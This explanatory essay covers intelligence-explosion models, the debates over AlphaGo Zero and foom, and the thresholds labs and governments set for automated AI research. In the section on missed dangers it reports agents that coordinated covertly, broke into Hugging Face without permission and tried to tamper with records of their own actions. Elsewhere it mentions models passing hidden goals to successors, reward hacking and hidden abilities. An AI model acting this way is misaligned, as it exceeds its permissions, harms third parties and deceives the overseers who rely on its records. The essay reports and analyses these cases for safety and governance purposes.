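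Whitfill and Wu's simpler model gave a σ of 2.58, which would make an explosion possible. Their other model, in which they counted experiments at the size of the largest current models, gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, to the point where human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

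The second result has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on it as on training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, although the second model is supposed to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

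Ho and Whitfill used a simpler correction. They gave computing power a weight of about two-thirds and labour one-third, based on how AI companies divide their research spending. If only labour grows, r falls to a third of its previous value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. The 1.39 in the table would become 0.46, and nine doublings would take more than 23 years.

This assumes a ρ of 0, the top of Forethought's range, where it thinks the returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion. So the disagreement is about more than ρ. If better algorithms let a company run more useful experiments on the same computers, both inputs grow and dividing by three is too harsh. If only full-size experiments are useful, dividing by three may be about right or even too generous.

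Small experiments helped Facebook's Go researchers choose a better training procedure, but misled Anthropic's agents about what would work at production scale. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest checking systematically which small-scale improvements still work in large models.

Until someone does this, an r well above 1 and an r well below 1 are both reasonable readings of the evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also found the data inconclusive, but considered runaway growth plausible enough to prepare for.

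### Designs that people did not make

The worry about oversight applies whatever the value of r. AlphaGo Zero's designers could explain the purpose of every term in its learning rule because they had written it. DiscoRL and AIDE² produced results that their designers had to study afterwards and understood only in part. Chan and colleagues expect that as people do less of the research, they will have fewer opportunities to notice problems and will gradually lose the expertise to fix them.

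If an AI system decides its own goal, what it trains on and how it is tested, people have much less to go on when they judge the result. People already don't fully understand the systems they build. Nobody can read AlphaGo Zero's strategy from its weights, and its designers had to watch it play to find out what it had learned. But they knew its goal, what it had trained on and how it had been tested, because they had decided all of these themselves.

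A flawed system might also pass its flaws to its successor. This could happen by accident. For example, a model that overrates flattering answers would reward flattery if a company used it to grade the next model's training. A system could also do this deliberately if it had goals its developers did not intend and acted to pass them on. Ord warns that a single system of this kind could corrupt all the later ones.

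Small risks add up over many generations. Suppose each new system has a 2 per cent chance of acquiring a serious flaw that the tests miss, and that such flaws are never removed. The chance that the latest system has one is 1 − 0.98^n after n generations, or about 10 per cent after five and 45 per cent after thirty. In practice, some flaws would cause harm, and people would then discover and correct them. Faster progress leaves less time for that, and Ord adds that larger jumps between releases give society less chance to learn from systems of intermediate power.

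AI systems might also remove flaws by doing safety research and checking each other's work. In AIDE², the rate of reward hacking fell even though no one had asked for a reduction. However, an AI checker may have the same faults as the system it checks, and Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

The oversight argument fits Sandberg's sign better than the speed argument does, because it is directly about who designs the system. But by that argument, where a proposal comes from may matter less than what people do with it. AlphaGo's engineers studied their optimiser's results and understood their program better as a result. Adopting a proposal because it scores well, without knowing why, is riskier, even if a person thought of it.

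### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero restarted an old argument about how quickly AI could advance. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, mainly through recursive self-improvement, while Hanson thought foom was very unlikely.

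In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that the program supported his side of the debate. It had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. Its design was simple, and it came from one laboratory without specialised parts from many other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than human players, without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

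If that is right, Sandberg's warning sign may come too late. People could design a system that becomes dangerously capable after a few days of training, before any software has proposed a better design.

Hanson replied that the debate was about how quickly one system could overtake the rest of the world across most of the tasks in an economy, and Go is one task. Computer science had already produced many simple, general tools with superhuman results, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. In Hanson's experience, software that does many things combines such tools in complicated ways, and most of its value comes from many small improvements by many teams. To him, a large jump in a narrow product was normal and weak evidence about broad systems. He had estimated that, at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries.

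The history of AlphaGo Zero partly supports both of them. The system trained extremely fast, but its main ideas had accumulated over decades in many laboratories, and DeepMind was not the only team to make them work. That looks more like Hanson's picture of shared progress than like one laboratory getting far ahead of all the others.

Yudkowsky has turned out to be closer to right about general systems. Language models with fairly simple designs now write software, prove theorems and hold conversations, and an estimate of centuries looks far too long. But no company has pulled far ahead of all the others. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. The improvements AI systems have made to AI have also mostly been small.

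Yudkowsky has since revised part of the story. In 2021 he said he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a system needs to start generalising, and by how much its abilities grow with more computing power. He could now imagine people scaling a system to somewhat above human level without any recursive self-improvement. This also made it more plausible to him that AI might stay for a while at levels that are impressive but not superintelligent, although he doubted that the extra time would necessarily help. If he is right, very capable AI could appear before the warning sign of self-improvement.

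### False alarms and missed dangers

If Sandberg's sign is read literally, the automatic tuning of AlphaGo was already a false alarm. A stricter sign could avoid such false alarms by requiring, for example, a new learning rule instead of new settings, or a change that makes the system better at proposing the next change. But each added requirement makes the sign appear later. If the sign required Good's ultraintelligent machine, it would never give a false alarm, but it would come too late to be useful as a warning.

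There is also no obvious date when AI systems began proposing their own improvements. Over about ten years, software progressed from choosing settings to designing networks, learning rules and whole programs, and people still did part of the work at every stage. In the feedback model, the outcome depends on how much of the research AI does and whether r is above 1, not on when AI makes its first proposal.

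Even a real explosion would be hard to recognise at the start. With r at 1.39, the second doubling takes only about five weeks less than the first, and measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to hide the difference. We can't use the smooth equation to work out how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth, so *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) replaces it with a model in which improvements arrive at random times.

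Serious harm could also occur without an AI system proposing its own improvements. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. They did not need to design better AI to do this, and neither does a person who uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon.

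### The fire alarm essay

Yudkowsky (2017) raised a different problem in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published the same month as Sandberg's remark. He argued that people might see a warning sign and still do nothing. He began with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent responded, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Those students looked to the actors to see whether there was an emergency, and the actors seemed calm.

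Yudkowsky thought that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but none that would work like a fire alarm, because people could always explain a particular achievement away. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, which often goes off for no reason. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky used AlphaGo as his example. Some people had expected a computer to master Go only shortly before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. When AlphaGo mastered the game, one could conclude that AI techniques had become surprisingly general, or that Go was easier than people had thought. Yudkowsky leaned towards the first reading but accepted that the second was defensible. He said such doubts are reasonable because the first impressive feats AI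 achieves will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

Yudkowsky also did not trust experts to see the real thing coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. These cases are memorable because the experts were wrong, and Yudkowsky grants that other people said "fifty years" when it was true. But he argues that the experts' sense of difficulty was much the same in both situations, so it is a poor guide to timing.

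Self-improvement is open to the same kind of dispute as AlphaGo. When software finds a better network or learning rule, a sceptic can say that people defined the search, that the idea recombines old ones, or that the gain was small. These objections have often been correct, including for much of the work from AutoML-Zero to AlphaEvolve. But because sceptics can raise them every time, no single discovery is likely to convince everyone.

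Yudkowsky may have been too pessimistic about people's willingness to speak up. He expected that anyone who talked about imminent danger would risk embarrassment until very near the end. In 2026, Chan's co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and many universities publicly called for urgent preparation for an intelligence explosion, though they described the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They recommended action without first agreeing that any one sign had settled the matter.

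## How have laboratories and governments turned the warning into thresholds?

Sandberg's warning sign was a remark to a reporter that obliged no one to act. AI companies have since published safety frameworks that set out warning signs and what the company will do when one appears. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have thresholds for automated AI research, which depend on how much of the research AI systems can do or how much faster research has become, not on whether software originated an idea.

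### The companies' thresholds

The definitions below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. In May, OpenAI (2026) called its framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Google DeepMind updated its framework to version 3.1 in April 2026 but kept its critical levels for AI research.

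| Threshold | What triggers it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
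| Google DeepMind, acceleration | People have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Stronger security and a review of the evidence for safety |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with tighter security |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation | Public risk reports with outside review, logging of AI development, and security and alignment work |

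Anthropic explains its speed test in the most detail. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest pace it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to research. Further acceleration must also seem likely. Because gains multiply, doubling the pace squares the year's gain. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing each year and get 3 times as much out of each unit, a year's progress is a factor of 9, and two years' progress in one year would be a factor of 81.

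In August 2025 OpenAI placed GPT-5 below High for self-improvement, and that November Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of the company's research levels. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 does not necessarily meet High, although it sounds close, because an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer and High depends on how much a model helps every researcher. OpenAI does sometimes report that a model may have reached a top level, as in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

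Anthropic's case is harder to judge. In February 2026 it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two research thresholds it then had, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out confidently was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy and removed the entry-level threshold. The current policy still requires Anthropic to report on the risk of sabotage by its models, whether or not they can do a junior researcher's job, and leaves open the possibility of adding earlier thresholds.

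The remaining threshold is now within the range of published estimates. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was a factor of 1.9, just short of a doubling. METR did not use exactly the comparison in Anthropic's policy, so its estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The answer may now depend on which earlier period is the baseline.

### What happens at the line, and who decides

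Anthropic's first policy promised to pause development if its safeguards were not ready for the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The 2026 rewrite replaced this promise with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

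Anthropic still commits to delay only when it has or will soon have a model above the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer had a significant lead. Anthropic remains free to pause at other times. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it means the commitment is weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

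Google DeepMind's rules put more emphasis on preventing theft. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly strong security for models that can speed up or automate AI development, because society might not be able to keep up if such abilities spread uncontrolled. That September, the company extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use. This closed a gap, since a model can do AI research for its developer without being released.

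Each of the three companies decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, finds the new version better but still too dependent on internal judgement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for hiding its abilities, but that OpenAI's safety report on the model, the system card, lists no outside evaluator for self-improvement. OpenAI has also not defined a "superhuman research-scientist" or said which safeguards would meet the Critical standard. Anthropic requires outside review when a risk report covers a model above the threshold and leaves out important information, but its own leaders decide whether a model is above it.

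### What each kind of test would miss

A speed test can fail to detect AI taking over research if ideas are getting harder to find. In the feedback model with r at 0.7, AI systems do all the research and progress still slows, so a speed test might never trigger. People could still lose their understanding of how new systems work.

A speed test may also come too late. With r at 1.39, the pace of software progress doubles after about 9 months and reaches five times its original level after about 15, some four months before the model breaks down. A company that waited for a fivefold pace to last "several months" would confirm it near the end of those four months. Anthropic's twofold test would give more warning, but a doubling is harder to distinguish from noise.

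The replacement tests avoid the problem of measuring speed, but they could miss a system that has a large effect without replacing everyone. If people kept only the 5 per cent of the work that sets direction, as in the Amdahl's law example, research could go almost seven times faster even though the company still needed its researchers. Google DeepMind's version is stricter in this respect because automating one team is enough to reach the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic partly address the problem by combining replacement with a speed test.

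Sandberg's condition would miss agents that only carry out people's ideas, even if they do so ten times faster. It would also raise alarms about trivial cases, such as a language model proposing a new learning rule for balancing a pole. But it could detect a change in who designs AI before the pace of development changes. It would be difficult to apply in a company where people and agents exchange thousands of suggestions and nobody records who made them. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, which could make such a record possible, although its policy gives other reasons for keeping them, such as finding security problems and suspicious behaviour.

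### Rules from outside the companies

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at a meeting in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

This statement is closer to Sandberg's concern than the companies' thresholds are, because it is about people's part in the process. But it requires only that people approve and help, so a system could invent a better learning rule and still comply if people approved the change and helped to make it. The wording also leaves open how much approval is enough. Someone who starts an eight-day run like that of AIDE² has approved the process, but not each of the rewrites it keeps. The statement has no legal force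 and sets no test for whether a system has the forbidden ability.

Legislation deals with automated research less directly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists the abilities to self-improve and to automate AI research among possible sources of serious risk. Companies that follow the code must consider these abilities but do not have to stop at any particular level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the code and California's law, has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but no separate tier for self-improvement.

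California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The law sets no threshold for automated research, though in principle it could make a company's own threshold enforceable. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But OpenAI and Anthropic address their legal duties in separate documents, so a threshold in a voluntary framework doesn't automatically become a legal duty.

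Some of the pressure for stronger rules comes from inside the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools matter because a threshold is of little use if nobody can slow down after crossing it.

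### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), while still opposing a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and a limit on how quickly AI can help build better AI. He also wants to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

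The speed limit is the proposal most relevant to Sandberg's warning. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI makes calculations more efficient or writes code to filter data, as it has for years. At the other, AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He would set the limit between these ends by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

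This avoids having to decide who had an idea or how much AI has sped up research. A regulator would need to know only when a company finished training a model and what it then used the model for. But someone still has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable and which research improves capabilities. A method for supervising strong models, for example, could make them both safer and more useful.

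The rule could also miss improvements to the scaffold. AIDE² produced a better research agent in eight days without changing a language model's weights. A company could do the same with a model whose waiting period had already ended.

Anthropic is trying a shorter period than the recommended 60 to 90 days. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to competition and investor pressure. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

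### The case that the plans are too weak

A wait slows research by less than its full length because researchers continue with the previous model. If the older model lets them work at a fraction *f* of the pace they would have with the new one, a wait of *w* days costs

delay = *w* × (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.8, for example, a 60-day wait causes a 12-day delay. The total delay depends on how many models go through a wait and how much better each one is than the last.

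*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated the total delay with a detailed model of AI progress.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
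|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Both sets of figures rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland, who works on that project, says the estimates are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. He thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

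These delays are small by Amodei's own standard. In September he argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. Lifland supports waiting periods, partly because the short trial lets a company practise, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate that agreement, and would rather limit the computing power used for AI research than block individual models.

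Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14 days. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all other progress stopped during each one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best safety practices far from adequate.

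A short wait could still help oversight by giving people some time to find faults before a model can influence its successor. Whether the wait is long enough depends on how long a proper examination takes. METR spent 11 weeks (77 days) assessing research at Anthropic. Examining a single model is a different task, but a review that long would fit within the longer part of Amodei's range and not within 14 days.

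### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, attacked the plan from the other side, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argues in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a company with one family of models can afford but makers of many small, specialised models cannot. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he had proposed relying on product liability instead of a system of approvals.

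Some supporters of regulation share the worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticised Trump for saying AI needed no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

How far the objection applies depends on whom a law covers. In October Sacks criticised a bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies. A fixed limit does have this problem, because more companies can afford to exceed it as computing gets cheaper. A limit that moved with the largest models would avoid this, but it would also exempt smaller models that can be dangerous.

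The charge fits the waiting period less well than it fits the audits. The wait would most hurt a company whose new model was far better than its old one, and would not affect a startup adapting an existing model. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm even if they follow the new rules. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. He argues that liability is necessary but not enough, which seems right for the largest risks, since a company can't compensate people for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

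Leaders of other companies have also asked for limits. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed making companies prove their safeguards before AI could pass each new level of intelligence compared with people. Demis Hassabis supported a British call for a global agreement that people must always control AI. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.
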